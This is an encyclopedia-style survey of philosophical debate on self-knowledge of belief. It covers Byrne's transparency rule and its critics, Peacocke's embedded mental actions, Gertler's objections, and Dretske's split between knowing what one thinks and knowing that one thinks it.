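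But Byrne requires less for following a rule. In his example, Mrs Hudson hears the bell and follows the rule "if the doorbell rings, believe that there is someone at the door". She isn't breaking the rule when a bell rings out of earshot, and she can respond to a bell without knowing that she has heard it. BEL can work in the same way. The woman has to believe that the shop is shut before she can use the rule, but she doesn't first have to check that she believes it.

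### Whether such an inference can justify anything

Matthew Boyle calls the inference "mad". Suppose the woman asks herself what reason she has to think she believes that the shop is shut. "Because it is shut" does not answer the question, since she can easily see that it might be shut without her believing it. "Because I accept that it is shut" would be a good answer, but she could give it only if she already knew what she believed. In *Looking Without to See Within*, on the Blog of the APA, Edward Mark describes this as a dilemma in which Byrne's account is either mad or circular.

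Peterson reports Byrne's reply that someone who noticed how poor her evidence was would keep her knowledge, because she could also recognise that the inference reliably leads to the truth. Peterson isn't persuaded, since it seems strange to say that someone knows something if she is aware that her only evidence for it is poor and her reasoning from it is flawed. Barnett agrees with Boyle's conclusion but thinks Byrne has an answer to this version of the argument, because anyone who accepts Byrne's view would say that a clear-headed person would approve of the inference.

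Barnett begins his own argument with a broken barometer. Someone has every reason to think the barometer works, sees that it reads "low", and concludes that the air pressure is low. Even if she is right, she doesn't know it. One explanation is that the fact she starts from must be a reliable sign of the fact she infers. That would rule out BEL, because the shop's being shut is not a reliable sign of anyone's beliefs. Another is that the process of going from one belief to the other must be reliable, which would allow BEL. The two explanations give the same result for nearly all ordinary inferences, and Barnett accepts that Byrne can choose the second. He thinks the problem is with justification, because a person is justified in inferring a conclusion from a premise only if she can take the premise to show that the conclusion is true. He tests whether BEL allows this by looking at what else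 good reasons let people do.

A good reason for a conclusion still supports it when the reason is only supposed. Someone who hasn't looked at a working barometer can suppose that it reads "low", conclude within the supposition that the pressure is low, and assert that if the barometer reads "low", the pressure is low. If the existence of life on other planets were a good reason for her to think that she believed in it, she could likewise assert that if there is life on other planets, she believes there is. She could do the same with any statement, and would have to conclude that she believed every truth. Barnett remarks that this would amount to thinking herself an omniscient god. He derives similar absurdities from other standard forms of reasoning.

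Byrne has compared BEL to a rule in modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility. A logician who has proved a statement without relying on any assumptions may add that the statement is necessarily true, but she may not do this with a statement she is merely supposing. BEL could be restricted in the same way to premises that a person actually believes. Barnett replies that the logical rule isn't a good rule of reasoning in the relevant sense. If the logician knows that she has proved the statement, her having proved it may be a good reason to think it necessary. The equivalent reason for BEL would be that the woman believes the premise, which would make the account circular again. Byrne could answer that the woman only has to respond differently to beliefs and suppositions, without forming an opinion about which is which. That seems possible, but it is no longer clear that the premise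 itself is her reason.

Confidence in a reason also carries over to what it supports. If rain is a good reason to expect a tennis match to be cancelled, someone who is fairly sure it will rain can be fairly sure the match will be cancelled. But someone who is only fairly sure it will rain can usually tell that she doesn't quite believe it will. Philosophers disagree about how confident a person must be to count as believing something, so the point is clearer if she thinks there is an even chance of rain. If rain were her reason for thinking she believed it would rain, she should be about half confident that she believed it, but she can be certain that she doesn't.

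Barnett's last test concerns the possibility that it will rain without a person expecting it. Before she forms an opinion about the weather, she can't dismiss this possibility. If she later comes to believe it will rain, BEL allows her to dismiss the possibility solely on the ground that it will rain. But the possibility includes rain, so it is hard to see how the fact that it will rain could count against it.

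He also notices a difference in what happens later. Suppose that on Monday she believes it will rain on Tuesday, and concludes that the match won't take place and that she believes it will rain. When a better forecast arrives, she gives up her conclusion about the match, but not her conclusion that on Monday she believed it would rain.

Together these tests make a strong case that the woman's reason for thinking she has a belief is not the believed fact itself. They don't show that she lacks knowledge of her belief, and Barnett finds it hard to deny that people are usually justified in what they say about their beliefs. Byrne could therefore keep BEL as a description of how one belief leads to another and stop calling the process an inference. The reviewers point out that his explanations of privileged and peculiar access would work just as well. But he would then have to explain why people's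 thoughts follow this pattern. If a special mechanism turns beliefs into beliefs about them, Byrne loses the economy he counts as a main advantage of his account over inner sense. He might say that people use the same mechanism for ordinary reasoning. Barnett replies that it would need extra controls to stop it from operating on suppositions and partial confidence, so nobody yet knows how economical it would be.

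### Making up one's mind

Richard Moran agrees with Evans that people answer questions about their beliefs by considering what is true, but he denies that they infer anything. Mark illustrates Moran's view with two ways of answering the question "What will I have for dinner?" A guest at a dinner party finds out what the host is cooking, while a diner with a familiar menu chooses. Moran thinks people normally settle what they believe the way the diner settles what she will eat, by deciding. When the woman wonders what she thinks about the shop, she decides what to think by considering the shop, because she ought to believe only what is true. Once she has made up her mind, she has nothing left to discover about her belief.

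Moran still has to explain why she knows what she believes. In his later work, he says she is entitled to assume that her reasoning settles what she believes, since her reasoning would otherwise be pointless. Antonia Peacocke, in *Embedded Mental Action in Self-Attribution of Belief*, objects that Moran himself thinks people's reasoning often fails to settle what they believe. In those cases the assumption would mislead the woman, and a friend who knew her habits might judge her beliefs better. The assumption also concerns her own reasons for and against believing something, so she would apparently need to know what those reasons were, and Moran doesn't explain how she knows that.

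Byrne objects that people often have nothing to decide. When asked about Barack Obama's birthplace, someone who believes that he was born in Hawaii just remembers that he was born there, without reconsidering the evidence. BEL applies whether she has just reached a conclusion or is recalling an old one, although how well it handles stored beliefs is a further question.

Boyle defended Moran with an argument about speech. Someone who understands what she is saying can state that the shop is shut when she thinks there are good enough grounds for it. If she is sincere, she takes the statement to be true, which is to believe it. So she is entitled to put "I believe that" in front of any sincere statement. Byrne replies that Boyle has shown that her words will be true, not that she knows they are. The reply is fair, but it applies equally to the self-verifying character of BEL, which is why Byrne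 relies on the assumption that the method works. He also points out that Boyle's argument doesn't depend on deliberation, because it covers statements about matters the speaker settled years ago.

In a later paper, Boyle gives up the idea of two separate states and holds that believing something and knowing that one believes it are two aspects of a single state, which he calls "knowingly believing". The woman already tacitly knows that she believes the shop is shut, and thinking about the shop makes this knowledge explicit. Since she never moves from a fact about the shop to a fact about herself, she makes no bad inference. But on this view, she must have the knowledge whenever she has the belief. Peacocke objects that people are sometimes surprised to discover that they believe something. Boyle has to say that they knew about the belief all along, and that this knowledge was as hard to reach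 as the belief itself, which Peacocke finds very implausible. She also thinks Boyle doesn't explain how things as different as believing something and knowing that one believes it could be a single state.

### One act that is also a self-ascription

Peacocke keeps Boyle's idea that there is no step from world to mind, but applies it to acts of judgment rather than lasting states. She begins with a writer who is inventing dialogue for the actors Lupita Nyong'o and Idris Elba and needs a reply for Nyong'o to make to a compliment. When the writer thinks of "You flatter me!", she already thinks of it as something Nyong'o could say, because that is what she was looking for. She doesn't need to reach that conclusion separately. Peacocke calls this an embedded mental action, a single act that belongs to two types because of what the person set out to do.

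The same thing can happen with judgments. Suppose someone tries to think of a fact they have learned about Abraham Lincoln. In judging that he was born in Kentucky, they also judge that they have learned this. According to Peacocke, people discover their beliefs in this way. To say what she believes about the shop, the woman sets out to judge whether it is shut, and she already regards whatever she is about to judge as one of her beliefs. In judging that it is shut, she also ascribes that belief to herself.

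Peacocke argues that the self-ascription is true because nobody can judge that something is so without believing it at least for that moment. As an example of a very short belief, she describes a traveller who reads "34B" on a boarding pass, believes for a second that it is the gate, and starts walking towards gate 34B before realising that it is the seat number.

Peacocke also has to explain why the self-ascription is knowledge and not just true by luck. The woman can't mistake someone else's belief for her own, because she doesn't have to work out whose belief it is. She is conscious of what she is judging, and she is aware that she is judging and not, say, supposing or hoping, because a person who does something intentionally has some awareness of what she is doing. And because she understands what a belief is, she knows that judging is the right way to find out what she believes. Peacocke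 contrasts her with an imaginary man, Erraticus, who often answers questions about his beliefs by supposing something and then announcing that he believes it. Even when he happens to make a judgment instead, he doesn't know what he believes, because he lacks the concept of belief. The child who adds "I think" by rote might lack it too.

Peacocke's account deals well with the cases that trouble Byrne. The fortune-teller's client has a bad reason for his belief, but he doesn't use that belief as a reason for anything, so the bad reason doesn't undermine his self-ascription. Supposing that there is life on other planets is not judging that there is, and neither is giving it an even chance. A critic might say that people seldom deliberately try to identify their beliefs. Peacocke thinks they do so quite often, and that in any case privileged access requires only a method they could use whenever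 they wanted.

Peacocke's account is less outward-looking than Byrne's, however. By thinking about the shop, the woman settles what she believes. She can tell that she is believing it, not just supposing it, because she is aware of her own mental activity, and nothing about the shop gives her that awareness. Peacocke therefore explains knowledge of belief partly through another kind of self-knowledge, which Dretske's model doesn't supply.

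### What follows for perception

Aydede thought that doubts about whether people infer what they believe would naturally extend to experiences. Boyle's complaint does seem to apply to Byrne's rule for seeing. The exact colours and shape of a hawk are no better evidence that somebody sees it than a shop's being closed is evidence that somebody believes it is closed. In both cases the rule works because a person must be in the right state before she can use the premise, not because the premise supports the conclusion.

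Peacocke's remedy doesn't carry over to perception so easily. She says it extends to any state that a person can bring about by an intentional mental action, such as an intention, which one can form by deciding what to do. The woman can decide to judge whether the shop is shut, but she can't make herself see a red ball by an act of thought. Someone who gives up inference in both cases would therefore need a separate account of perception, perhaps Morgan's, on which people move directly from what an experience presents to the belief that they see it.

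Boyle would accept separate accounts, since he rejects the demand that one explanation cover all self-knowledge. Byrne would not, because he thinks that if the outward-looking method failed for some mental states, his account of belief would also be in doubt.

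## Which beliefs the method can reach

A woman has been reading with the curtains drawn and hasn't thought about the weather. A friend asks whether she believes it is raining. If she follows Evans's advice, she looks out of the window, sees the rain and says that she does. She believes it by the time she answers, but she didn't when the friend asked.

Shah and Velleman (2005), in *Doxastic Deliberation*, trace the problem to an ambiguity in the question "Do I believe that p?", which can mean "Do I already believe it?" or "Do I believe it now that I am answering?" They compare this to asking someone whether she intends to vote. Deciding on the spot to vote makes "yes" the right answer if the question is about her intention as she answers, but not if it is about what she intended beforehand.

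Shah and Velleman suggest finding out what one already believes by asking oneself whether p and noticing the first answer that comes. The person must not reason about it, because reasoning might change the belief she is trying to detect. Even then, her first thought may be misleading. If she wants to know what she believes now, she can reason about whether p, but that can fail too. A nervous passenger may conclude that the plane won't crash and find that he still believes it will. Shah and Velleman count this as a failure of rationality, because he was trying to settle his belief by reasoning and didn't succeed.

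García Rodríguez makes a sharper distinction in *Expression and the transparency of belief*. On his view, when someone deliberates and then says "I believe that it's raining", her words are an episode of the belief she has just formed, and she isn't ascribing a belief to herself. If he is right, Evans's question about a third world war may not be a question about self-knowledge when it is taken as an invitation to think about the war.

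### Gertler's argument

Gertler (2011), in *Self-Knowledge and the Transparency of Belief*, turns this worry into a general argument against Byrne's rule BEL. She considers several kinds of belief and asks whether the rule could reveal a belief the person already held when the question came up.

Gertler begins by allowing that someone who follows BEL and ascribes a judgment to herself may know that she is making it. But Gertler compares BEL to the rule "if you're wiggling your toes, believe that your toes are now wiggling". A person follows this rule by trying to wiggle her toes and, if she succeeds, forming the belief. The belief will be true, but she can't learn from this procedure whether her toes were moving a moment earlier. Gertler thinks privileged access involves more than the reliability Byrne describes. Someone who lacks a belief, and wonders whether she has it, should not normally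 end up ascribing it to herself, but the woman behind the curtains does.

The method looks more promising for explicit stored beliefs. Someone who learned long ago that Copenhagen is the capital of Denmark can recall it, judge that it is so and correctly say that she believes it. Gertler grants that this appears to be a straightforward use of BEL. Her main objection comes from cases in which a stored belief conflicts with a present judgment.

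Nick grew up believing that spilling salt would bring bad luck unless he immediately threw a pinch over his shoulder. He now knows this is a superstition, but whenever he spills salt he still feels a sense of doom and reaches for a pinch. When he feels self-destructive, he spills some on purpose and doesn't throw any. If he asks himself whether spilling salt brings bad luck, he will answer that it doesn't, and BEL will lead him to ascribe only that belief to himself. He could discover his belief that it does by picturing the grains falling and noticing his dread, but he would then be attending to his own reactions rather than to any fact about salt.

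Gertler's other example is Lucy, who has long believed that she will marry her partner, Schroeder. On a day when she is worried about money, someone asks her about their future. She thinks of Schroeder's obsession with the piano and his poor financial prospects, and says she doubts they will ever marry. Her evidence as a whole still favours the marriage. Gertler bases the case loosely on a 1993 study by Timothy Wilson and Dolores Kraft, which found that people who are asked why they feel as they do about a partner tend to give reasons that are easy to put into words, and often change their feelings to match. So Lucy might lose the belief she was supposed to report by answering the question. The study supports this only indirectly, because it concerned feelings and asked for reasons. BEL doesn't require anyone to list reasons, and Lucy might have answered correctly if she had given the first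 answer that came to mind.

A defender could also reply that people like Nick are rare enough for BEL to remain reliable. Gertler answers that people often keep a belief after discovering that there is no evidence for it, and she also cites tests of hidden bias. But whether hidden biases are beliefs is disputed. Tamar Gendler holds that habitual reactions that conflict with a person's considered view are a different kind of state, which she calls an "alief". Gertler thinks the disagreement is mostly verbal, because Nick's attitude combines with his desires to guide his actions as a belief would. She accepts that Nick may also believe that spilling salt is harmless. BEL would then let him correctly self-ascribe that belief but leave him ignorant of the contradictory one.

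The remaining kind is what Gertler calls an implicit dispositional belief. Few adults have considered whether there are bicycles on the moon, but most would quickly say there are none, without new evidence, so it is natural to say that they believed it all along. Asking them is unlikely to create this readiness to answer, so BEL seems well suited to revealing it. But the readiness indicates an existing belief only if it relies on what they already know. The woman behind the curtains is also ready to form a belief about the rain, but only by looking, so her readiness doesn't mean she already has one.

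Gertler concludes that a person who wants to know what she already believes has to look inward, at the information stored in her mind. She compares a diner facing a mirrored wall whose companion asks whether she can see in the mirror who is sitting behind her. The diner is interested in the person behind her, but she has to look forward, because turning round would spoil her answer. Similarly, someone can think about bicycles and the moon while drawing only on her own store of information. Evans's procedure breaks this restriction, since a person using it to find out whether she believes it is raining would usually look outside. Gertler thinks the restriction applies even to a perfectly rational thinker, who might not have an opinion yet, and that only an omniscient being, who already had a belief about everything, could safely look outward.

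### Recalling a fact and reconsidering it

Byrne denies ever recommending a fresh investigation. In his half of Byrne and Boyle, he says that examining the evidence now is not a way to find out what one believed earlier, though Evans's example is easily misread as suggesting it. In his own example of Obama's birthplace, one recalls a fact without reopening the question. According to Vidal (2019), in *El autoconocimiento de las creencias*, Byrne's later book applies this to Evans's question about whether there will be a third world war. A man who already believes that there won't be one can use BEL without weighing any evidence. If he later deliberates and changes his mind, he can use it again to learn of his new belief.

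This answers the objection for beliefs like the one about Copenhagen. Conlan, Merlo and Wright (2020), in *Eyes Directed Outwards*, the review that denies anyone follows BEL, argue that this answer won't cover every case. A neurotic may be obsessively convinced that there will be a war, and a mother may be convinced that her son is innocent although someone caught him stealing. They may never have investigated the matter, and so may have no earlier finding to remember, but both can say at once what they believe. Byrne could reply that the neurotic asks himself whether there will be a war, answers yes and applies BEL. The reviewers object that the neurotic is really attending to his own fixed opinion. The same could be said of anyone who recalls the capital of Denmark, since she isn't examining Denmark. Byrne needs only the claim that her thought is about Copenhagen and not about herself.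 That claim seems right, but it means that much "outward-looking" self-knowledge doesn't involve examining the world.

Gertler's point about information needs a separate answer. Roche (2013), in *Self-Knowledge – A Defense of an Extrospective Account*, distinguishes taking in new information from making new use of old information. The woman can avoid new information by leaving the curtains closed. Gertler thinks she would also have to tell her stored information apart from new information, which would already be a kind of self-knowledge. That doesn't seem necessary, since closed curtains keep her from learning about the weather whether or not she can sort what she knows by when she learned it. She does have to understand that the question is about what she already thinks, but she can do that without knowing the answer.

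Making new use of old information is harder to avoid. Suppose a woman knows that the corner shop shuts on public holidays and that today is one, but has never put the two facts together. When someone asks whether she believes the shop is shut, she puts them together and says yes. She has learned nothing new from outside, but she may have been on her way there to buy milk, which would suggest that she didn't already believe it was shut. Gertler admits that the difference between having an implicit belief and merely being ready to form one may be a matter of degree. If so, there may be no definite answer to whether the woman already believed that the shop was shut.

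### When judgment and conduct disagree

In *Judgment as a Guide to Belief*, Silins defends the method while accepting that it can go wrong. A person can judge something without believing it, as when a traveller judges by a slip that her flight leaves at noon, then realises that she doesn't think so and never did. Silins holds that a conscious judgment still gives her some justification for ascribing the corresponding stored belief to herself. That justification comes from the judgment, not from the fact about the flight, so he avoids the complaint that facts about the world are poor evidence of anyone's beliefs, though he gives up the guarantee that made BEL attractive.

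Vidal argues that the guarantee fails even when someone deliberates carefully. In his example, taken from Christopher Peacocke, a professor considers the evidence and judges, for good reasons, that foreign students are as capable as those from her own country. She sincerely says she believes this, but her recommendations and other academic decisions consistently favour the local students.

According to Vidal, she unconsciously believes that the foreign students are less capable. If she merely lacked the belief that they were equally capable, we would expect her decisions to be more even-handed. He thinks a belief must have lasting effects throughout a person's thought and behaviour. On his view, her unconscious belief doesn't respond to reasoning and prevents her judgment that the students are equally capable from having such effects, so the judgment never becomes a belief. She can still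 follow BEL, which requires only that she make the judgment, but she then ascribes to herself a belief she doesn't have. If Vidal is right, BEL is therefore not self-verifying.

Annalisa Coliva and Akeel Bilgrami distinguish beliefs that are commitments, which a person forms by deliberating and is responsible for, from beliefs that are dispositions outside her direct control. On their view, the professor would have a belief of each kind, and the two would contradict each other. Her statement about what she believes would then be true but incomplete, like Nick's statement that he believes salt is harmless. Vidal thinks his own explanation is simpler. On his account, the professor's false belief about what she believes is enough to explain why she asserts that the students are equally capable and uses this as a premise in her reasoning.

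It is hard to see why that settles the matter. If she sincerely asserts the claim and reasons from it, she does much of what people do when they believe something, and Vidal has to say that none of this counts without the deeper effects. Vidal also rejects Eric Schwitzgebel's view that in such cases neither "she believes it" nor "she doesn't believe it" is correct. Byrne might reply that BEL works only under normal conditions, when nobody has a contrary unconscious belief. Vidal calls this ad hoc, because hidden bias may be widespread and nothing is wrong with the professor's reasoning or her grasp of what a belief is.

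### Having no opinion, or only a tentative one

People can usually also tell when they don't believe something. Silins points out that someone who asks himself whether it will rain a month from now may answer "maybe", but if he asks whether he believes that it will, the right answer is often "no". His answer about the world therefore doesn't carry over to the question about his mind, and Silins restricts the method to finding beliefs that someone has. BEL has the same limitation, since someone who doesn't think that it will rain has no premise to start from.

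Conlan and his co-authors describe two further rules that Byrne adds to fill the gap. Under the first, NOVIEW, a person who is badly placed to know whether p should believe that she doesn't believe p. For example, she may reason that she is nowhere near New Delhi, hasn't read an Indian newspaper today and hasn't telephoned anyone there, and conclude that she has no belief that it is raining there. Under the second, CONFIDENCE, a person who believes that p should believe that her confidence is high if the belief has strong credentials and low if it has weak ones.

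Neither rule is self-verifying, because people sometimes believe things they are badly placed to know and can be wrong about how well placed they are. Conlan and colleagues object that knowing one has no opinion would then be much less secure than knowing one has a belief, whereas the two seem equally secure. Byrne welcomes this difference for NOVIEW. But NOVIEW can also conflict with BEL. A neurotic who admits he has no evidence of a coming war would conclude from BEL that he believes war is coming and from NOVIEW that he doesn't. CONFIDENCE has a further problem because its condition mentions a belief, so a person must find out that she has the belief before she can use the rule.

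It seems simpler for a person to discover that she has no opinion about the weather in New Delhi by asking herself and finding that no answer comes. This applies Shah and Velleman's method for existing beliefs to a case where there is no belief. But the absence of an answer is a fact about her, and she doesn't learn it by considering New Delhi.

Tentative opinions raise a similar difficulty. In another of Shah and Velleman's examples, someone adds up a long column of numbers and gets 1,234. She takes this to be the total but doesn't trust her arithmetic, so she says that she suspects it is right and won't believe it until she has checked. Shah and Velleman hold that she is treating the total as a hypothesis that she may accept while testing it, and that she can often decide whether to keep testing or to let it count as a belief. If so, knowing that her opinion is tentative depends partly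 on knowing what she means to do next, which she can't learn by looking at the numbers.

### How closely judging is tied to believing

The method works best for a judgment someone is making as she answers, because answering the question about the world produces the judgment she then ascribes to herself. How well it works for stored beliefs depends on what a belief is. Declan Smithies, quoted in *Book Symposium* (2021), defines believing something as being disposed to judge it true when one considers the question. By this definition, the professor believes that foreign students are equally capable, and Nick has no belief that spilled salt is unlucky. BEL would reach nearly every stored belief, as long as considering the question didn't change the disposition. Taken literally, however, the definition also implies that the woman behind the curtains already believed it was raining, if she was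 disposed to look outside before answering. It therefore seems to need Gertler's restriction to evidence the person already has.

Vidal thinks a belief must also guide what someone does and feels. If so, a judgment is only one sign of a belief, and the professor would learn more about her beliefs by rereading her recommendations than by thinking again about her students. Roche, who defends another outward-looking account, also thinks Byrne's version relies on a contentious assumption about how judgment and belief are related, and he tries to do without it. How we define belief makes little difference in many everyday cases, because people usually act as they judge. A woman who judges that the corner shop is shut, for example, will normally not walk there to buy milk.

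## Knowing the content of a thought and knowing the attitude

A woman who thinks about the corner shop to find out what she believes about it has to get both the content and the attitude right. Byrne, Moran and Peacocke each offer a single explanation of how she knows both. Dretske treated the two separately in papers published between 2003 and 2012, holding that people have a privileged way of knowing what they think, but no privileged way of knowing that they think it.

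In *Knowing What You Think vs Knowing That You Think It*, Dretske defends externalism. Suppose that nobody can think about peanuts without having had the right dealings with peanuts. Critics argue that anyone who knows by introspection that she is thinking about peanuts could then work out, without looking, that peanuts exist or once existed. Dretske replies that critics and externalists alike falsely assume that introspection reveals both the content of a thought and the fact that one is thinking it. If it reveals only the content, externalism is safe from this objection. Many people told him they couldn't make sense of this idea, so he tried to show that it is intelligible, without trying to prove it true.

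### Suzy, Clyde and the Philosophical Gazette

Suzy is three and has no developed concept of belief. Her mother can still find out whether Suzy thinks the dog is loose by asking her, "Is the dog loose?" The mother may know better where the dog is, but Suzy's answer is an excellent guide to what Suzy thinks. Suzy can't regard the dog's being loose as something she thinks, because she doesn't understand what thinking is. Dretske concludes that she knows what she thinks without knowing that she thinks it.

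A critic will object that this is a trick of wording. Suppose the answer to a hard sum is 24, and 24 happens to be on the blackboard. A pupil who reads the board knows which number is there but doesn't know the answer. Suzy may likewise know the proposition about the dog as "what I told Mommy" without knowing it as what she thinks. Dretske concedes the point, and to meet it he needs someone who understands the relevant description and applies it correctly.

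In Dretske's example, Clyde's friend Harold telephones on a clear line to say that he is going away for two weeks. Unknown to Clyde, several practical jokers like to call him and imitate Harold, and he can't tell their voices from Harold's. Clyde correctly believes that Harold is speaking, but he doesn't know it, because the caller could easily have been a joker. Dretske maintains that Clyde still knows what Harold said, since he heard him say it. The critic can answer that, strictly, Clyde knows only what the caller said. Dretske rejects this standard as too strict but agrees to work with it.

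Dretske therefore changes the story so that Clyde traces the call to a telephone that only Harold could have used. Since Clyde knows that the caller was Harold, even the strict critic must accept that Clyde knows what Harold said. But Clyde learned what Harold said by listening and who said it by tracing the call, and he could not have identified the caller by listening alone. Dretske can now grant that nobody knows what she thinks without also knowing that she thinks it, because he needs only the claim that the two pieces of knowledge can come from different sources. He suggests that he may have learned from others, perhaps his parents or Descartes, that he thinks, and that he can still discover what he thinks by introspection.

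The last case comes from the 2012 papers. Roche and Roche report in *Dretske on self-knowledge and contrastive focus* that Dretske imagines the *Philosophical Gazette* has promised to publish everything he writes and always keeps its promises. He learns what the journal will publish by looking at his own page, but he knows that the journal will publish it because of the promise. This is closer to thinking than the telephone call is, because he produces the sentence himself and doesn't have to investigate anything each time. Similarly, someone might have learned long ago that she has thoughts and now need only notice what they are.

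### The two sets of alternatives

The claim still sounds contradictory. If a woman thinks there is beer in the fridge, the correct answer to "What does she think?" is that she thinks there is beer in the fridge, and anyone who knows this seems to know that she thinks it. Roche and Roche resolve the apparent contradiction using Dretske's early work on knowledge, which holds that knowing something means being able to rule out certain alternatives to it.

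In an example from 1972, Alex knows that a friend has collected an inheritance that the friend could get only by marrying. Alex also correctly believes that the bride was Bertha, but he inferred this from two false beliefs about who runs a local women's organisation. He can rule out that his friend merely lives with Bertha, but he can't rule out that his friend married Beatrice. So whether Alex knows that his friend married Bertha depends on which alternative is in question.

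Dretske's claim about thought has the same structure. Suppose that a woman thinks that P. There are two sets of alternatives she might have to choose between:

Thoughts can differ in content while the attitude stays the same, as when someone thinks that P, thinks that Q, and thinks that R. They can also differ in attitude while the content stays the same, as when she thinks that P, hopes that P, and fears that P.

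On Dretske's view, she has a privileged way of telling which member of the set about content is true, but no such way for the set about attitude. A privileged way of knowing is one that is better than other people's ways and unavailable to them. "Thinks" covers only conscious thoughts in which she accepts that something is so, not stored beliefs.

The *Gazette* case may show how someone who knows that she has thoughts could discover what they are, but it doesn't show how she could tell a belief from a hope. The journal has promised to print everything Dretske writes, so he can find out what it will publish by looking at his page. He couldn't do that if it printed only some of his sentences. Nobody has a similar guarantee that she believes everything that comes to mind, since people also hope, fear and imagine things.

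### Why the beer is no evidence of the thought

Dretske begins his case against a privileged way of knowing the attitude with an example about his cousins. He can easily tell them apart, but nothing in their appearance shows that they are his cousins. Roche and Roche, in *Authority without privilege*, explain how he extends this point to thoughts. A woman who thinks that it is snowing in Miami is aware of that proposition and can tell it from others. To learn from the proposition that she thinks it, she would have to find something about it that marks it as one of her thoughts.

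Dretske argues that she can't, because a proposition, unlike a fact, indicates nothing. If snow is falling in Miami, that fact is good evidence that the television news has reported it, since the news reliably covers unusual events. But the proposition that snow is falling there may be false, and someone can consider it whatever the weather is and whatever the news has reported, so it isn't evidence of either. For the same reason, Dretske thinks, it isn't evidence that anybody thinks it.

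Dretske had asked much the same question in his paper on zombies. He grants that it is easy to know what one is thinking. When a woman thinks "I think there is beer in the fridge", her thought about herself contains the thought about the beer, so she can't get the content wrong. He wants to know how she gets from the beer to a fact about herself. He invents the word "crock" for a rock that you are seeing. If you were a zombie, you wouldn't see anything, so there would be no crocks. But a crock looks exactly like any other rock, so you can't find out that you are conscious by finding one. Similarly, a proposition that the woman thinks differs from one she merely could think only in that she thinks it, so she can't find out that she thinks it by examining the proposition.

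Dretske begins by granting that people know they aren't zombies, and asks how they know it. By the end of the paper he has found no answer, and he suspects that their conviction may come from confusing what they are aware of with their awareness of it. He thinks it doesn't help to insist that they know anyway, because "We can't do epistemology by stamping our feet." In *I think I think, therefore I am* (2011), he applies the same doubt to Descartes's argument. The step from "I think" to "I am" is valid, but it is of little use to people unless they know the premise. He suspects that people find the argument impressive because they all assume they know that they think.

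Byrne's rule BEL offers a rival answer. Nobody can reason from the premise that there is beer in the fridge without believing it, so someone who follows the rule won't mistake a hope for a belief. Dretske replies to a similar suggestion in a note to the zombie paper. Some physical conditions are necessary for life, and anyone who believes that such a condition holds must be right, because they have to be alive to believe anything. But Dretske argues that they also need grounds to know it. Byrne doesn't think that knowledge of one's own beliefs needs good evidence. Roche and Roche note that a growing number of philosophers agree with him, and without the demand for evidence Dretske's argument lacks a premise it needs.

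### Whether knowledge of content survives

Dretske's premise that propositions indicate nothing may undermine his own account of how we know what we are thinking. To know that she is thinking of beer, the woman has to rule out that she is thinking of milk. Dretske holds that she can do this because she is aware of the proposition about beer. Roche and Roche object that, if his premise is true, her awareness of a proposition can't rule anything out.

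Roche and Roche ask us to suppose that you know the woman is thinking something, and that you happen to be thinking that there is beer in the fridge. You are aware of the same proposition as she is, and you have the same background knowledge, that she is thinking. You still can't conclude that she is thinking of beer and not of milk, so it is hard to see how she could conclude it from the same awareness. The *Gazette* case doesn't help, because there Dretske watches himself writing, which is an event and so can be evidence. The equivalent would be to watch himself think, which he says nobody does. Roche and Roche add that, by Dretske's own standards, privileged knowledge requires awareness of something that other people can't be aware of, but anyone can consider a proposition about beer.

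This seems decisive against the 2012 version, but the 2003 paper suggests a better reply. Dretske considers a thermometer whose pointer rests at 70. The pointer's position carries information about what temperature the instrument represents, given that it represents temperature at all. It doesn't show that the instrument is a thermometer rather than a badly designed wind gauge or a doorstop, because that depends on what its makers intended. The information lies in a state of the instrument, not in a proposition that anyone can consider. Likewise, the woman's thought is a state of hers and your thought about beer is a state of yours, so your thought reveals nothing about her.

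The reply changes Dretske's account considerably. In his earlier example, a pressure gauge had only to look at the world to find out what it represented. The thermometer should "look inward, at itself", and would have to look outward to learn whether it represents anything. Dretske still denies that people are aware of their own thoughts in the way they are aware of beer bottles, so he must explain how people use the information those thoughts carry.

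If a person's inner states can carry information about her thoughts, it is also hard to restrict that information to content. In *How I know I am not a Zombie*, Grundmann uses Dretske's definition, on which a signal carries the information that something is so if the signal would not have occurred otherwise. A belief would have arisen in a different part of the mind if it had been a perception, so its location carries information about which attitude it is. Similarly, a state's role in guiding behaviour carries the information that it represents something, because the state would not have acquired that role without the history that gave it content.

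An obvious objection is that lightning might strike a swamp and produce an exact duplicate of Grundmann, whose states would play the same roles without having any such history. Grundmann answers that this possibility is too remote to matter. An evil demon could also produce the experience of a table, yet Dretske doesn't conclude that seeing a table carries no information about tables. The reply is fair, but it shows only that the information is present. For the woman to know that she believes there is beer and doesn't just hope so, something in her would have to respond to the role of her state and so cause her to think that she believes it, and looking at the fridge wouldn't be enough for that.

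### Authority without knowledge

Roche and Roche recommend giving up privileged knowledge of both content and attitude but keeping what they call authority. They take the idea from another of Dretske's examples, in which a young child, Sarah, runs to the door because she thinks her father is home. To find out whether she thinks so, we can ask her whether he is home. Her yes is evidence of what she thinks, whereas her mother's yes is evidence of what her mother thinks. Sarah doesn't need to know anything about her own mind to be the right person to ask, just as a car's fuel gauge is the right thing to check for the fuel level although it knows nothing.

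Sarah keeps her authority even if her answers are unreliable. Suppose that a yes from either Sarah or her mother makes it 90 per cent likely that the speaker thinks the father is home. Suppose also that the chance that Sarah thinks so is 60 per cent if her mother does and 20 per cent if her mother doesn't. Given a yes from the mother, the probability that Sarah thinks he is home is

> 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56,

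compared with 0.9 given a yes from Sarah. Roche and Roche prove that Sarah's answer is always the better evidence under certain conditions. The two speakers must be equally reliable but fallible. The mother's thinking so must be some evidence that Sarah does, but weaker evidence than Sarah's own yes. And the mother's answer must bear on Sarah's thoughts only by way of what the mother thinks.

In *First Person Authority without Glamorous Self-Knowledge*, Kemmerling also explains first-person authority without appealing to special self-knowledge. He attributes it to the ability to think out loud, which every normal speaker has. But he counts judging, doubting and merely grasping a thought as different ways of having it, so a speaker who voices a thought hasn't made clear which attitude she takes.

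This kind of authority explains why other people should ask Sarah, but not how people know their own minds. It also suits belief much better than other attitudes. Roche and Roche argue that Sarah is an authority on her attitude as well as its content, because she wouldn't have said yes if she had merely suspended judgment. Their argument works because a sincere yes expresses a belief, but asking Sarah whether her father is home won't reveal whether she wants him to be.

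### One fridge, four attitudes

A woman on her way home has the thought that there is beer in the fridge. Dretske's restriction to content hardly stops her from finding out whether she believes it. She can ask herself whether there is beer, and if she answers yes, she believes there is. This link between answer and belief is why even Suzy's answers are so informative.

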